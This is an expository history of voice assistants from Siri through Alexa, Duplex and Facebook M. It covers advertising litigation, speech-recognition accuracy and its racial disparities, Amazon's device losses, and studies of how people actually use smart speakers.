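The program then works out which services to call. The model lists each service's inputs and outputs. A restaurant guide takes a cuisine and a place, and returns names and ratings. The booking service OpenTable takes a restaurant, party size and time, and returns free tables. The program can therefore pass the guide's results to OpenTable, combine duplicate entries and show the user a short list. Once the user picks one and confirms, the program sends the booking.

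Cuisine, party size and time are slots, which dialogue systems had used for decades. Siri added a single description that it used to understand the request, ask for missing details and call outside companies' services. Engineers could add a second booking service by describing what it needed and returned, without changing the conversation. However, they had to build every domain by hand. Siri accepted many more phrasings than Wildfire, but for a task that nobody had modelled, it could at best offer a web search.

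### What Apple kept

Apple bought the company in April 2010 and built Siri into the iPhone 4S, which it announced in October 2011. Bianca Bosker's history of the company, *Siri Rising* (2013), counts 42 web services behind the original app. Apple dropped most of them and connected Siri to the phone's own programs instead:

| Task | Siri app, February 2010 | iPhone 4S, October 2011 |
|---|---|---|
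| Find a restaurant | Several local guides | Yelp |
| Book a table | OpenTable | No |
| Order a taxi | Taxi Magic | No |
| Buy event tickets | StubHub and others | No |
| Add a calendar appointment | No | Yes |
| Set an alarm | No | Yes |

In the restaurant example, the new Siri could list Italian places and put the dinner in the user's calendar, but the user had to make the booking. Apple restored a link to OpenTable in 2012.

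Exchanging bookings for tasks on the phone made some sense. In early 2010 an outside app could not write to the iPhone's calendar, whereas Apple could give Siri any access it wanted. Setting an alarm also takes one step on a device Apple controls, while a booking takes several steps and involves at least two other companies, any of which can fail. But the app's bookings were closer to the errands people give a human assistant, and Apple still advertised Siri as an assistant that could get things done.

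Siri's speech recogniser came from Nuance, the company that had bought Dragon's technology, although neither Apple nor Nuance acknowledged this until Nuance's chief executive confirmed it in 2013.

### The advertisements and the first tests

*In re iPhone 4S Consumer Litigation* (2014), a ruling by the federal court for the Northern District of California, describes Apple's campaign in detail. Apple called Siri "the coolest feature of the new iPhone 4S", a phone that started at $199 when the previous model started at $99. A promotional video said many devices could recognise words, but the breakthrough was "the ability to understand what you mean and act on it". The website told customers to talk the way they normally talked. At the launch, though, the presenter said that Siri was still in "beta", or unfinished, and that users could not ask it everything.

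Seven of the ten television commercials for the phone were entirely about Siri. In "Road Trip", a couple driving to Santa Cruz asked about barbecue in Kansas City, a rodeo in Amarillo and the size of the Grand Canyon. In "Rock God", a guitarist asked how to play "London Calling" and got the chords, then had Siri text two friends about a concert. Siri handled every request promptly. Each commercial ended with the disclaimer "sequences shortened", which covered Siri's slower responses in real use but not its possible mistakes.

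A Huffington Post blogger repeated the requests from "Rock God" word for word, and Siri managed two of the seven on the first try. Daniel Balassone, one of the people who later sued Apple, asked how to play an A chord, and Siri offered a web search for "how do you plan a quart". When he asked about a B minor chord, Siri searched for it in his music collection. The first failure was a speech recognition error. In the second, Siri recognized the important words but seems to have treated "play" as a request for a song, an easy mistake for a domain model that covers music but not guitar lessons.

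Reviewers were kinder but noticed the same limits. David Pogue of the New York Times praised Siri's grasp of context. Jacqui Cheng of Ars Technica thought it sometimes handled casual language well, but found it less reliable as her requests moved away from stiff commands.

Gene Munster, an analyst at the investment bank Piper Jaffray, ran the largest early test of Siri in June 2012. His team asked it 800 questions in a quiet room and 800 on a busy Minneapolis street. In the room, Siri understood 89% of the questions and answered 68% correctly. On the street, it understood 83% and answered 62% correctly. Siri had understood about two-thirds of the questions it failed to answer correctly in the room, so most of those failures came after speech recognition. Munster tested only questions, and Siri might well have done better at setting alarms and sending text messages.

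### Fazio v. Apple

Frank Fazio sued Apple in March 2012, and three other buyers joined him in seeking to represent iPhone 4S customers generally. They said the advertisements had led them to believe that Siri could perform the tasks shown "on a consistent basis", and that they had paid extra for a feature that often could not. Fazio had asked Siri which of two McDonald's sandwiches had more fat and, after a long wait, got the reply "I don't understand". Another plaintiff got a similar reply when asking for the date of St Patrick's Day.

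In its first motion to dismiss, Apple (2012) argued that the plaintiffs had not identified any false statement or shown which advertisements they had relied on. It said they had read its claims selectively and ignored its disclosures. It also pointed out that they had not used the 30-day return policy or the one-year warranty. In the same document, Apple called Siri "breakthrough" software with "cutting-edge" speech recognition.

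Judge Claudia Wilken dismissed the complaint in July 2013 but let the plaintiffs amend it. She dismissed the amended version for good in February 2014. She held that words such as "amazing" and "breakthrough" were "mere puffery", vague praise that cannot support a claim of false advertising. That left the demonstrations in the commercials. The plaintiffs didn't claim that Siri always failed or that Apple had promised perfection, so Wilken had asked at a hearing how often they expected it to work, and whether 90% would be good enough, or 50%. They never gave a figure. Without one, she wrote, Apple could not know what it had to defend, and the court could not decide whether a reasonable customer would have been misled. She added that reasonable customers know commercials are unlikely to show failed attempts.

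The plaintiffs' warranty claim failed partly because they had not given Apple a reasonable chance to fix the problem, as the law required. Fazio sued on the day he sent his letter of complaint, and two others waited only four days.

The Ninth Circuit's *In re iPhone 4S Consumer Litigation* (2016) upheld the dismissal by two votes to one. The majority agreed that failing to meet "undefined expectations of consistency" did not make the advertisements misleading. Judge Barry Silverman dissented, writing that the plaintiffs had been specific enough because they listed what the commercials showed Siri doing, said it didn't do those things and described what it did instead. He called Apple's argument that no commercial had promised consistency "baloney", since no refrigerator commercial promises to keep food cold consistently either. According to the consumer group Truth in Advertising, the court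 refused to rehear the case in May 2016.

Wilken was asking for a task success rate, and Munster had published something close to one more than a year before the plaintiffs amended their complaint. That figure might have helped them, but they would still have had to show what rate the commercials implied. An assistant that handled 90% of requests correctly would get seven in a row right only about 48% of the time (0.9⁷), so an unbroken run of successes suggests high reliability. Silverman's comparison is slightly unfair to Apple, because a refrigerator that works at all nearly always keeps food cold, while every speech system sometimes fails. But buyers in 2011 had years of experience with refrigerators and almost none with voice assistants, so they had little besides the commercials to judge Siri by. The courts ruled only on whether the complaint was specific enough, so nobody had to prove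 in court how well Siri worked.

### Neural networks break the plateau

In 2010, the year Apple bought Siri, Robert Fortner's widely read essay *Rest in Peas* declared speech recognition, Siri's main input technology, dead. It used benchmark results from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to argue that accuracy on conversational speech had stopped improving in 2001, at about 80%, while people could reach 98%. Fortner wrote that more data and faster computers no longer helped, and that DARPA and Microsoft had turned to other goals. He concluded that the statistical approach of the previous two decades had "hit a dead end". As he read them, researchers who had once hoped that speech recognition would lead to artificial intelligence were now saying that they needed artificial intelligence first. John Pierce had reached a similar conclusion in 1969.

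Speech recognisers in 2010 still used hidden Markov models, and most used Gaussian mixtures to judge how well a slice of sound fitted each of a model's states. A Gaussian mixture describes the typical measurements for one state as a handful of overlapping bell curves, and a slice scores well if its measurements fall near the middle of one of them. This worked, but it was clumsy, because the measurements for a sound vary in complicated patterns that take a great many bell curves to cover.

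*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a joint paper by groups at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, describes the deep neural networks that replaced the mixtures. A deep neural network passes its input through several layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them. In Microsoft's system for telephone speech, the network took in 11 neighbouring slices at once, about a tenth of a second of sound, passed them through seven layers of 2,048 units, and gave a probability for each of 9,304 states. Because all the states shared the same layers, recordings of one sound could help the network recognise others.

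One adjustment made the network fit the old system. A hidden Markov model needs the probability of the sound given the state, but the network supplies the probability of the state given the sound. By Bayes' rule, the recogniser can divide by how common the state is:

P(sound given state) ∝ P(state given sound) / P(state)

In an invented example, the network gives a state of "f" a probability of 30% and a state of "th" 20%, and the "f" state makes up 3% of the training slices and the "th" state 1%. Dividing each probability by that share gives scores of 10 for "f" and 20 for "th", so the sound is better evidence for "th", even though "f" is more probable overall. The chains of states, the language model and the search for the best sentence did not change.

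Researchers had tried neural networks in recognisers since the 1980s, but lacked the computing power and training methods to make large ones pay off. Hinton and colleagues report these error rates:

| Material | Hours of training speech | Gaussian mixtures | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone conversations, first test | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| Telephone conversations, second test | 309 | 23.6% | 16.1% |
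| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |
| Microsoft's Bing voice search (whole requests wrong) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 (more for the mixtures) | 16.0% | 12.3% |

The network removed about a third of the errors on telephone conversations, but only 7% of those on broadcast news. The telephone figure also somewhat overstates its advantage over older systems. The best of them, which trained on 2,000 hours of speech and went over each recording several times to adapt to the speaker, had already reached error rates of 18.6% and 17.1% on the same two tests. Those rates are close to Fortner's plateau, and the network beat them only slightly. But it used a single pass and less than a sixth of the training speech, so it had plenty of room to improve. By 2016, Microsoft's researchers had reduced the error rate on telephone conversations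 between strangers to about 5.8%.

Fortner was largely right about the flat graph and right that the old method needed replacing, but he wrongly expected that machines would have to understand language first. He had also listed Microsoft among the organisations that had given up, yet its researchers produced the telephone results the next year.

Google put a neural-network recogniser into Android phones in 2012, and Apple moved Siri to one in July 2014. A better recogniser could not help with Balassone's B minor chord, but Alex Acero, who led Siri's speech team, told the journalist Steven Levy in 2016 that the change had cut Siri's error rate by at least half in every language. Apple published no test to support that figure.

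### Google Now and Cortana

Google Now, Google's first answer to Siri, arrived with Android 4.1 in July 2012 and tried to give people information before they asked for it. It used their searches, calendar and location history to predict what they would want to know, and displayed it on small cards. For example, it could infer where someone lived and worked from where their phone was at night and on weekdays, and warn them of a traffic jam before they usually left.

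Eric Horvitz's rule for when an agent should act explains why cards suited this job. If a useless card wastes two seconds and a traffic warning saves ten minutes, a card is worth showing when its chance of helping is above about 0.3% (2/602). The calculation changes if the phone buzzes for every card, or if the user loses patience after the twentieth useless one. Google also had to keep a detailed record of people's movements to make the predictions. Google Now mostly gave people information and left them to act on it.

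Microsoft announced Cortana for Windows phones in April 2014. Its designers interviewed human personal assistants and learned that some kept a notebook about the person they worked for. Cortana had a Notebook too, a page where users could read and correct the interests, places and close contacts it was using. This was an unusually direct attempt to give people the control over their agents that Maes had called for in 1997. Cortana could also attach a reminder to a person, so a user who wanted to ask their sister about her new job would see a note the next time she called. Few people could try Cortana at first, because Windows phones made up less than 3% of the smartphones sold that year.

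## 2014 to 2022: Alexa and the smart speaker business

Siri, Google Now and Cortana all started on phones, which people hold close to their mouths and whose screens they can read when speech fails. In November 2014, just after its own phone had flopped, Amazon offered invited customers the Echo, a loudspeaker with no screen. Its assistant, Alexa, answered requests from across the room. Amazon had bought two of Alexa's components, a British question-answering system called Evi and a Polish speech synthesiser called Ivona. Amazon (2015) opened sales to all US customers in June 2015 at $179.99. Its announcement quoted a CNET reviewer who thought the Echo might be the closest thing to a *Star Trek* computer at home.

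### How an Echo handled a request

A voice from the far side of a kitchen reaches a microphone faintly, mixed with its own echoes and other noise. The Echo had seven microphones and used beamforming to pick out the voice. Sound takes about a fifth of a millisecond to travel seven centimetres, so a voice from one side reaches the nearest microphone slightly before the farthest. In the simplest version of beamforming, software delays the earlier signals until all the copies of the voice line up, then adds them together. With perfect alignment, the voice becomes seven times as strong, while noise that varies randomly between microphones becomes only about 2.6 times as strong (√7). But a television directly behind the person talking gets the same boost as the voice. Amazon also trained its speech recogniser on a large amount of distant speech.

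The Echo detected its wake word on the device itself. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues broke into the software of a first-generation Echo to see how this worked (*Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, 2020). The wake-word model took up less than two megabytes and scored sounds from 0 to 1. If the score was above 0.57, the Echo turned on its light and began streaming audio to Amazon. A score between 0.1 and 0.57 counted as a near miss, and the Echo sent no audio. The threshold fell to 0.43 while the Echo was playing music or in a call, presumably because its own sound made the wake word harder to detect.

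With a lower threshold, the device misses fewer of its owner's calls but wakes by mistake more often. These mistakes add up because the device is always listening. A detector that makes one decision a second for 16 hours a day, and wrongly wakes once in 100,000 decisions, will wake by mistake about four times a week.

In May 2017 Amazon added a second check, in which a more powerful recogniser in the cloud also looks for the wake word. If it finds none, it stops the stream, but by then the Echo has uploaded at least a second or two of sound. If both checks wrongly detect the wake word, the upload can easily last ten seconds or more. *LeakyPick* (2020) reports that an Echo Dot, a smaller model, reliably woke to 89 words other than "Alexa", some of which sounded very different from it. The test counted every word that got past the device's own check, so the cloud may have rejected some of them.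 These errors became more embarrassing in the summer of 2019, when journalists reported that manufacturers' employees were listening to customers' recordings to transcribe them. Many companies paused the practice.

Once a user said the wake word, cloud servers did nearly all the remaining processing. They transcribed the request, matched it to an intent and sent back the spoken answer as an audio file.

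### Microsoft's claim of human parity

By 2016 some researchers believed that machines could transcribe speech as well as people. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) compared a Microsoft research system with professional transcribers on a standard set of recorded telephone calls. The set included Switchboard calls, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and CallHome calls, in which friends and relatives talk freely.

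Researchers had usually put the human error rate on such calls at 4%, the figure in Lippmann's 1997 comparison. Microsoft's team found that the figure came from a "personal communication" and decided to measure the rate again. They added the test calls to a weekly batch of commercial transcription work without comment. As usual, one transcriber typed each call and a second corrected the text.

IBM's researchers thought the resulting figures looked too high. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) report a new measurement using three transcribers chosen for the quality of their past work. The transcribers listened to the audio three or four times, and a senior colleague then checked their transcripts.

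| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's recogniser, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's recogniser, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM's best transcriber, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |

Microsoft's lead over its transcribers on Switchboard was about 20 words out of 21,400. On CallHome, IBM's best transcriber made 40% fewer errors than Microsoft's transcribers, mainly by leaving out fewer words. Both measurements can be right, because Microsoft tested professionals doing routine work and IBM tested professionals taking great care. Microsoft's 2016 recogniser had matched ordinary commercial transcription but not the best that people can do.

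Saon and colleagues also note that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appear in the recordings researchers use for training. A recogniser can memorise how these people talk, so CallHome is a better test of how well it will recognise unfamiliar speakers. IBM's team called parity on CallHome "a distant dream". In August 2017 Microsoft announced an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, the same as IBM's best transcriber. In its follow-up paper, *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), Microsoft acknowledged the debate over how to measure human performance.

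Microsoft's result came from a large research system, so it did not show how well Cortana would understand its users, especially those whose way of speaking was rare in the training recordings.

### Error rates for Black and white speakers

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested the commercial speech-to-text services of Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. It used 2,141 clips from each group, matched by the speaker's age and gender and the clip's length. The services' average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft had the lowest rates, 27% and 15%, and Apple the highest, 45% and 23%. Black men had the highest average error rate, 41%, compared with 30% for Black women.

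The difference in usefulness was larger than these averages suggest. If a transcript is useless when more than half its words are wrong, the transcripts were useless for 23% of clips from Black speakers and 1.6% of clips from white speakers.

Koenecke and colleagues then looked for the cause of the gap. The services' vocabularies contained 98 to 99% of the words that either group used, and the Black speakers' words were slightly easier for three public language models to predict. The gap was also just as large when speakers from both groups said identical phrases. These results point to the services' acoustic models, which had probably learned from too few recordings of African American English.

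The main weakness of the comparison is that the Black speakers lived in Washington, Rochester, New York, and a small town in North Carolina, while the white speakers all lived in California and were recorded for a different project. Some of the gap may come from region or recording quality, but dialect clearly mattered. The Rochester speakers used the fewest features of African American English, and their median error rate of 20% was close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento.

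*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) removed the regional difference by using speakers from Washington State, who all read the same kind of word list. In tests from 2022, four commercial recognisers had average error rates of 20% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, though IBM's showed no gap. Each group had only four speakers, so one unusual voice could have changed these figures considerably.

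The closest recent comparison, *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026), tested nine openly available recognisers on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same prompts. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group with all nine. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, got 8.5% of words wrong for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 had rates of 10.2% and 9.4%, too close together to establish a difference. Whisper's gap was smaller mostly because it made more errors for white speakers, so a Black user would still be better off with the Qwen model.

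People read prompts more clearly than they talk in interviews, so the fall from 35% to 8.5% greatly overstates the progress since 2020. A fairer comparison uses the textbook figure of 16.2% for leading systems, from around 2023 and 2024, on interviews with speakers of African American English, which would mean errors had fallen by about half. In *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) use the same collection of read prompts as a case study and warn that analysts can reach wrong conclusions if they look at only one trait of the speakers.

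Real conversations remain much harder to transcribe. *Decoding disparities*, a 2024 study of recorded conversations between nurses and patients at home, found that even the best of four systems, Amazon's general transcription service, had a median error rate of 39%. According to *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, the median was 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients.

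Newer models do not reliably close these gaps either. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 recognisers from 2021 to 2025 on eight sets of recordings, mostly of people who speak English as a second language. The gap between standard accents and the worst-served accent shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight sets. Developers test every new model on mainstream American English, but many never test it on other accents, so they can make it worse for those speakers without noticing.

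### Skills and their templates

Once Alexa had a transcript, it had to work out what the user wanted. Amazon's own language experts could not keep up with requests for new features, so the company built tools that let other programmers add their own voice applications, called skills. In Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Just ASK*, Amazon engineers explain the system with a skill that reads horoscopes. Its developer defines one intent, GetHoroscope, with two slots, SIGN and DATE, and writes a few sample phrases:

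| Sample phrase | A request that fits it |
|---|---|
| what is the horoscope for SIGN | "What is the horoscope for Leo?" |
| what will the horoscope for SIGN be on DATE | "What will the horoscope for Leo be on Friday?" |
| get me my horoscope | "Get me my horoscope" |
| SIGN | "Leo" |

The developer lists the twelve signs, and Amazon supplies a built-in slot that recognizes dates. The second phrase alone covers 4,380 requests in a year (12 × 365). When a user asks for Leo's horoscope on Friday, Alexa sends the intent and the two values to the developer's web service. The service looks up the horoscope and returns text, which Alexa reads aloud.

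Alexa matched requests to intents in two ways. One program recognised every phrase on the developer's list, with any permitted value in the slots, so a correctly transcribed request that followed a template always worked. A statistical model, trained on the same phrases, handled variations such as "tell me Leo's horoscope". The speech recogniser also used the list to give extra weight to sentences that suited the skill.

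The approach failed when a request did not fit any intent the developer had defined. "Will Leo and Virgo get along on Friday?" names two signs, but GetHoroscope accepts only one. Alexa might ignore Virgo and read out Leo's horoscope, or fail to answer. The developer would have to foresee the question, define a new intent with two signs and write code to answer it. A perfect transcript or a few more sample phrases would not help. New developers had to guess at such questions because they had no record of users' requests.

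Alexa skills were easy to write, and their number grew from about 1,000 in June 2016 to 25,000 in November 2017 and more than 90,000 by April 2019. But in January 2017 the analytics company VoiceLabs reported that 69% of the 7,000 or so skills then available had one customer review or none. It also estimated that a new user of a voice application had a 3% chance of still being active in the second week. VoiceLabs sold developers tools for retaining users, and reviews are only a rough measure of use, but missing reviews can't explain such a low retention rate.

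Part of the problem was finding a skill. A phone displays its apps as icons, but an Echo owner had to remember that a skill existed, what it was called and how to phrase the request. Amazon made this harder by keeping each skill separate and requiring customers to enable it before use, which it did to stop outside developers from spoiling Alexa's own features. Customers then had to name the skill in the request or open it first, and they could not use Alexa's other functions while it was open. Several skills could have the same name. Kumar and colleagues concede that keeping skills separate made them harder to reach and conversation less natural. Amazon later had Alexa suggest a skill when it could not handle a request itself.

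### Facebook M and Google Duplex

Facebook tried to avoid relying on templates by using people. In August 2015 David Marcus, who ran the company's messaging products, announced M, a text assistant inside the Messenger app. He said that, unlike its rivals, M could complete tasks such as buying gifts and booking travel, and that people trained and supervised its artificial intelligence. In practice, contract workers did much of what users asked for, including telephoning businesses, so M could accept requests that no programmer had foreseen.

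Facebook hoped that M's software would learn from the workers and gradually take over, because the service would otherwise need too many people to grow. If a request takes a worker five minutes, a million users who each make one request a day need more than 10,000 workers on eight-hour shifts. Messenger had about 700 million users at the time. Facebook offered M to only about 2,000 people, all in California, and closed it in January 2018. It kept a feature that suggested small actions during a chat, such as sending a payment. M showed that people would hand over complicated errands to an assistant that could do them, but it was poor evidence of what software could do.

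Google Duplex was built for a much narrower job. At a conference in May 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of Duplex calling a hair salon and a restaurant. It said "mm-hmm" at the right moment, and the people who answered seemed not to realise they were talking to a machine. Google did not answer when the news site Axios asked whether it had edited the recordings. Google's engineers were more cautious in a technical post the same day, writing that Duplex could converse only about the few subjects it had been trained on and passed a call to a human operator when it could not finish.

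A year later, Google told the New York Times that human callers placed about 25% of the calls and stepped into about 15% of the rest, so a person took part in roughly 36% of calls (25% + 15% of 75%). When the newspaper tried the service, people made three of its four successful bookings. Four bookings is a tiny sample, but the human share was clearly much larger than viewers could have guessed from the stage demonstration.

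In October 2020 Google said that 99% of Duplex's calls were fully automated, so the earlier evidence was not a good reason to dismiss it. The figure is the company's own, and it does not measure task success, because an automated call can still fail to get a table. But restaurant calls mostly involve a date, a time and a number of people, and human operators could supply examples of the exceptions until few remained, whereas M's workers faced a new kind of errand with every user.

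### Voice shopping and Amazon's losses

Alexa could serve Amazon's business without handling every errand, as long as people used it to shop. The Mac Observer's *Amazon Alexa Seen As ‘Colossal Failure,’ Set to Lose $10B in 2022* reports that Amazon sold Echos at or near cost and quotes an internal document on the company's aim to make money "when people use our devices, not when they buy our devices". According to Mobile World Live, the Wall Street Journal compared this to Gillette selling cheap razor handles to make money on blades.

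According to the 2015 announcement, a customer running out of something could ask the Echo to reorder it, and Alexa would find the item among past purchases and charge the usual card. Reordering suits a device without a screen because the customer has already chosen the product and doesn't have to compare unfamiliar ones by ear.

In February 2018 the consultancy OC&C predicted that voice shopping in the United States would grow from $2 billion a year to $40 billion by 2022. That August, The Information, a technology news site, reported that only 2% of Alexa owners had bought anything by voice in the first seven months of the year, and that 90% of those buyers had not done so again.

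The devices sold very well. Amazon announced in January 2019 that it had sold more than 100 million devices with Alexa, and SmartHouse's *Amazon Has Been Losing Billions For Nearly A Decade Flogging Hardware Devices* puts the total at more than 500 million by 2023. But Amazon sold its devices near cost, so high sales added little profit, and every weather question used computing that Amazon had to pay for.

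The loss figures come from journalists who saw internal documents or spoke to employees, not from Amazon's published accounts, and they cover different parts of the company. McGraw Hill's *Amazon’s Echo Fails to Live up to Expectations* (2022) cites the New York Times, Fortune (2022) cites the Wall Street Journal, and Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa on track to lose $10 billion this year* cites Business Insider. An extract on Slashdot gives the Journal's later and more detailed figures.

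| Original report | Period | Loss | Business covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 2018 | Over $5 billion | Echo and Alexa division |
| Wall Street Journal, 2022 | "Recent years" | Over $5 billion a year | All devices |
| Business Insider, 2022 | First quarter of 2022 | $3 billion | Alexa, Echo and the Prime Video service |
| Business Insider, 2022 | All of 2022 (forecast) | About $10 billion | Alexa and related devices |
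| Wall Street Journal, 2024 | 2017 to 2021 | Over $25 billion | All devices, including Kindles, Fire TV Sticks and video doorbells |

The Journal's two reports are consistent, since $25 billion over five years averages $5 billion a year. Neither gives a figure for Alexa alone, so they don't show that Alexa lost $25 billion. The $10 billion forecast is the least reliable number in the table because, according to TechSpot, it came from a single unnamed source.

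Amazon kept investing partly because its internal measures looked better than its results. According to GeekWire, these measures gave a rosy view of how much Alexa and the Echo added to the company's other sales. This effect is easy to overestimate because people who buy an Echo may already spend more at Amazon than other customers. Suppose Echo owners each spend $1,500 a year there and other customers spend $1,000. The difference is $500 a year, but if the owners were already spending $1,450 before they bought an Echo, the device added at most $50 per owner.

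Customers mostly used their Echos for free functions such as alarms and the weather, according to the Journal. A former senior employee told the newspaper that staff worried they had hired 10,000 people only to build "a smart timer". According to McGraw Hill, an effective hiring freeze in the Echo unit began in 2019.

In November 2022 the New York Times reported that Amazon planned to cut about 10,000 corporate and technology jobs, with the devices division hit hardest. That figure covered the whole company, and it matches the size of the Alexa workforce in the "smart timer" remark only by coincidence. Chief executive Andy Jassy told employees that Amazon had cut jobs in devices and books, but he did not state a loss for Alexa. David Limp, the head of devices, said the company was still committed to Alexa and would keep investing in it. In January 2023 Jassy raised the total number of cuts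 to just over 18,000, most of them outside the devices business. In November 2023 Amazon cut several hundred more jobs in the Alexa division and told staff that it was moving resources to generative AI.

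## 2014 to 2022: what people did with voice assistants

While Amazon was losing money on the Echo, researchers studied how people used voice assistants after the novelty wore off. Some interviewed users, and others collected recordings or the command histories that the companies kept. Both kinds of study found that people mostly made a few familiar kinds of short, simple requests.

### Interviews with regular and occasional users

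In the winter of 2014 to 2015, Luger and Sellen interviewed 14 regular users of voice assistants, all of whom had used one for at least a month. The users most often asked about the weather, and next most often set reminders. They usually spoke to the assistant while doing something else, such as cycling to work, driving or looking after children. One, a consultant, said setting an appointment or an alarm on his iPhone took four to seven steps without Siri.

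Apple had told customers to talk to Siri the way they normally talked. These users often started that way, with questions such as "should I take an umbrella?", and then shortened their requests until they worked. All 14 had learned to drop unnecessary words, choose simpler ones or speak more slowly and clearly. One had found that the single word "weather" was enough, because Siri "doesn't care what you say around it really".

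All but one of the people in the study had begun by playing with the assistant, for example by asking it for a joke or a song. Its designers had scripted witty replies to such requests. Luger and Sellen think these replies misled people by making the assistant seem to understand conversation, so that they expected it to handle harder requests too. Users with less technical knowledge started with higher expectations and tended to blame themselves when a request failed. The five who used Google Now, which had less of a personality, treated it as a way to search by voice and had a more accurate idea of what it could do. But two of those five were among the four most technically expert people in the study, so the product may not explain the difference.

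Most users tried a task two to six times before they stopped trusting the assistant with it. After that they kept to things like alarms and reminders. Few would let it place a phone call, because it might ring the wrong person. Four of the five women said it could not reliably recognise their voices. The men reported this problem less consistently, but five women are far too few to establish a difference.

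Cowan, Pantidi and colleagues (2017), in *What can I help you with?*, cite a survey in which 98% of iPhone users had tried Siri but only 30% used it regularly. To find out why, they recruited 20 people from a university, more than half of whom no longer used Siri. Each person tried six tasks with it, such as texting a contact and finding a recipe, and discussed the results in a small group the next day.

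Some were impressed, but they found that they often still had to use their hands when they tried to use Siri hands-free. One asked Siri to text John and had to tap the screen to choose which John, and by then typing the message would have been as easy. Another checked every alarm Siri set, which "probably defeats the entire purpose of its existence". They also disliked being steered to Apple's own apps, especially its maps.

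Two of the objections Cowan's participants raised had little to do with how well Siri worked. They felt foolish talking to a phone on a bus, and most were certain that Apple listened to everything they said and kept it. Several had switched features off for that reason. Luger and Sellen's regular users had not raised privacy as a major concern, so privacy worries may help explain why some people stop using assistants. But the two groups spoke to different researchers two years apart, and most of Cowan's participants were students.

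### Recordings and logs

Interviews depend on memory. Someone who sets a pasta timer every evening may not think to mention it, but will remember the day the assistant called the wrong person. A log lists every command the device registered, with its time and wording, so researchers can count how often people used each feature.

*Music, Search, and IoT* (2019), by Tawfiq Ammari and colleagues, analyses 193,665 commands from 82 Alexa users and 65,499 from 88 Google Home users. On both devices, the three largest categories were music, search and controlling lights and other household equipment. According to Mozilla, whose researchers took part in the study, Alexa users gave an average of 18 commands on the days they used it, and Google Home users gave 23. The median for Google Home was only 10, so some very busy days or households raised the average.

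Frank Bentley and colleagues had published a study of the same Google Home logs in 2018, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Bentley's team found that some kinds of commands grew longer over time but that people rarely explored new subjects.

A later and larger collection does provide an independent check. Trippas, Gallagher and Mackenzie (2024), in *Re-evaluating the Command-and-Control Paradigm in Conversational Search Interactions*, paid 173 Google Assistant users, mostly American and British, for their histories from 2021 to 2023. A program sorted the 392,919 spoken commands by subject:

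| Subject | Share of commands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Music and other sound | 40.2% | "play white noise" |
| Lights, televisions and other devices | 26.5% | "turn on the lights" |
| Alarms and timers | 5.6% | "cancel timer" |
| Weather | 5.4% | "weather today" |
| Factual questions | 5.4% | "what does a dinosaur sound like" |
| Time and date | 4.3% | "what time is it" |
| Everything else | 12.6% | "tell me a joke" |

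In Bentley's logs from 2016 and 2017, about 40% of commands concerned music and sound, 6% the weather and 6% alarms. Five years later these shares had barely changed, although Google had added many features. Trippas and colleagues also grouped the interactions into sessions, starting a new one after 15 minutes of silence. More than half the sessions contained a single interaction.

The weather came first in Luger and Sellen's interviews but makes up only about one command in twenty here. A trade survey of American owners, *Smart speaker owners agree that questions, music and weather are killer apps* (2019), also puts it in the top three. These results can differ because surveys count the people who use a feature, while logs count every command. Someone who checks the weather every morning and then changes the lights or the volume 15 times would count as a weather user in a survey, but only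 6% of their commands would be about the weather.

Logs contain the words the speech recogniser returned, which may not be the words the user said, and they usually can't show who was speaking. They also come from people who still use the device and are willing to share what they said to it. *He Is Just Like Me* (Garg and Sengupta, 2020) excluded some families because at least one member refused to hand over the logs. People who worry about privacy are therefore probably missing from this kind of research.

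Garg and Sengupta combined logs with interviews in 18 families that owned a Google Home, so they could distinguish how 34 adults and 25 children used it, which household totals would have combined. The adults mostly asked for music and controlled household devices, whereas the children mainly made small talk and told the speaker how they felt. Children aged five to seven often treated it as a person and became attached to it, but older children saw it as a machine and invented ways to test its intelligence.

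Audio recordings can show what happened before and after a command. For *Voice Interfaces in Everyday Life* (2018), Porcheron, Fischer and colleagues gave five British households an Echo for a month, along with a recorder that saved the minute before each "Alexa" and at least a minute after it. They collected 883 requests in just over six hours of audio.

In one recording, a family of four who had owned the Echo for about a week wanted a quiz over dinner. The mother said "set us a family quiz", and Alexa apologised that it could not find the answer to her question. Her daughter and then her son tried almost the same words and got similar apologies. Only when the father said "enable family quiz" did Alexa offer a quiz, called Neil Family Quiz. The apologies were worded as replies to a question, so the family could not tell from them that their instruction needed a different verb. A log of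 the failed commands would not show that all four people worked out the wording together.

The recordings also show people adapting to the device. The family fell quiet after someone said "Alexa", and others made short remarks during the pause before the request. After a request went unanswered for five seconds, the daughter said, "she didn't like that".

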